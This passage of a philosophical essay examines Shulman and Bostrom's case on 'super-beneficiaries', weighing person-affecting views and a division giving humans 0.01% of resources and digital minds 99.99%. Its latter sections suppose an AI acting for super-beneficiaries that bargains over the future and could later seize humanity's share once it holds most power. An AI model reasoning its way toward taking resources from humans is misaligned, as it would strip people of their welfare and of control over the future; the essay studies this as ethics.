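One response is never to create super-beneficiaries, because their claims would be so strong. Shulman and Bostrom attribute an argument of this kind to the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Beings with a greater capacity for welfare, or higher moral status, could oblige us to hand over our resources, so we have a moral reason, at least as humans, to oppose creating them. The argument accepts that the beings' claims would be valid, and it implies that stronger claims would give us more reason to keep them from existing.

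A person-affecting view supports this refusal. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Suppose ten people with utility √x share the 100 units equally, so that each has a utility of 3.16. If they create a being with utility 10√x and an AI then redistributes the units to maximize the sum, each person's utility falls to 0.95 while total utility rises from 31.6 to 104.9. Maximizing the sum therefore favours creating the being, but a strict person-affecting view forbids it because it makes the ten people worse off.

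This argument no longer applies once the being exists, because the being then has a utility of 95.4 to lose and its interests count like everybody else's. One of Goetz's readers asked why people who prefer no monster to a happy monster wouldn't kill it. Another replied that killing someone who asks to live is very different from preferring that they had never been born, which seems right. But then a policy of not creating super-beneficiaries has to succeed everywhere, since a single builder can create a being whose claims everyone else accepts.

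The strict view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and it doesn't protect those generations from super-beneficiaries. Our choices affect who will be born, so the people harmed in 200 years might never have existed if we had chosen differently. A milder view gives existing people extra weight. In the example above, the being gains 95.4 and the ten people lose 22.1 in total, so creating it would still be better if existing people's welfare counted four times as much, but not if it counted five times as much.

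People who think it important to create good lives would also see refusing to create super-beneficiaries as an enormous loss. Some other views require only that the future's total welfare be above zero, but even they could require very happy minds to offset the misery of others.

### The 99.99% division

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the future's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and 99.99% to super-beneficiaries. To a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

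How much humanity would get from a 0.01% share depends heavily on total wealth. If total wealth is 100 times today's, that share leaves humanity with a hundredth of what it has now. Humanity breaks even only when total wealth reaches 10,000 times today's.

It also depends on how quickly further wealth stops mattering to people. Suppose total wealth is a billion times today's, so humanity's 0.01% is worth 100,000 times what humanity has now. In the table, *y* is human wealth as a multiple of today's.

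| Human welfare | Value to humans of getting 0.01%, compared with getting everything |
|---|---|
| *y*/(*y* + 1) | 99.999% |
| log *y* | 56% |
| √*y* | 1% |
| *y* | 0.01% |

If welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, and today's welfare is set at zero, total wealth would have to reach 10^40 times today's before the division was 90% as good for humans. If welfare grows with the square root of wealth, the figure stays at 1% however rich the world becomes. Shulman and Bostrom's claim therefore holds only if human welfare levels off almost completely as wealth grows. The benefits of food and housing may level off this way, but this seems less likely for someone who wants to live for a billion years.

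The utilitarian's figure of 99.99% assumes that value is proportional to resources, but it hardly changes if this is wrong. The division would be 99.995% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything if value grew with the square root of resources, and 99.985% as good if it grew with the 1.5th power.

A summing AI would still prefer giving super-beneficiaries 100%, because the total would be higher. The division appeals mainly to parties who aren't sure of winning. Suppose humans and an AI acting for super-beneficiaries each have a 50% chance of winning everything, and each side sees the other's victory as worth almost nothing. If Shulman and Bostrom's percentages are right, agreeing to the division raises the AI's expected value from 50% to 99.99% of its best outcome, and the humans' from 50% to 90%. The AI has reason to refuse only if it is more than 99.99% sure of winning. Shulman and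 Bostrom also recommend the division as a hedge against being wrong about ethics, and would add measures to prevent minds that suffer with superhuman efficiency, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

Keeping the agreement is harder. Once the super-beneficiaries exist and have most of the power, taking humanity's 0.01% would raise the total again, and that remains true as long as the agreement lasts. If the agreement has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000.

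Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. Because Shulman and Bostrom hold that neither what a mind is made of nor how it came to exist affects its moral status, they ask whether this would be acceptable if the minds were human. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to engineering a child's genes to guarantee it. Nozick similarly asks whether we could breed "natural slaves" who would be content with their lot.

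One difference, however, is that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. Another is that a mild wish to respect humans needn't conflict with the mind's other aims. It is also hard to call minds slaves if they keep 99.99% of all resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in this arrangement to minorities that societies already protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But the arrangement could end if a single generation of minds left the wish to protect humans out of their successors.
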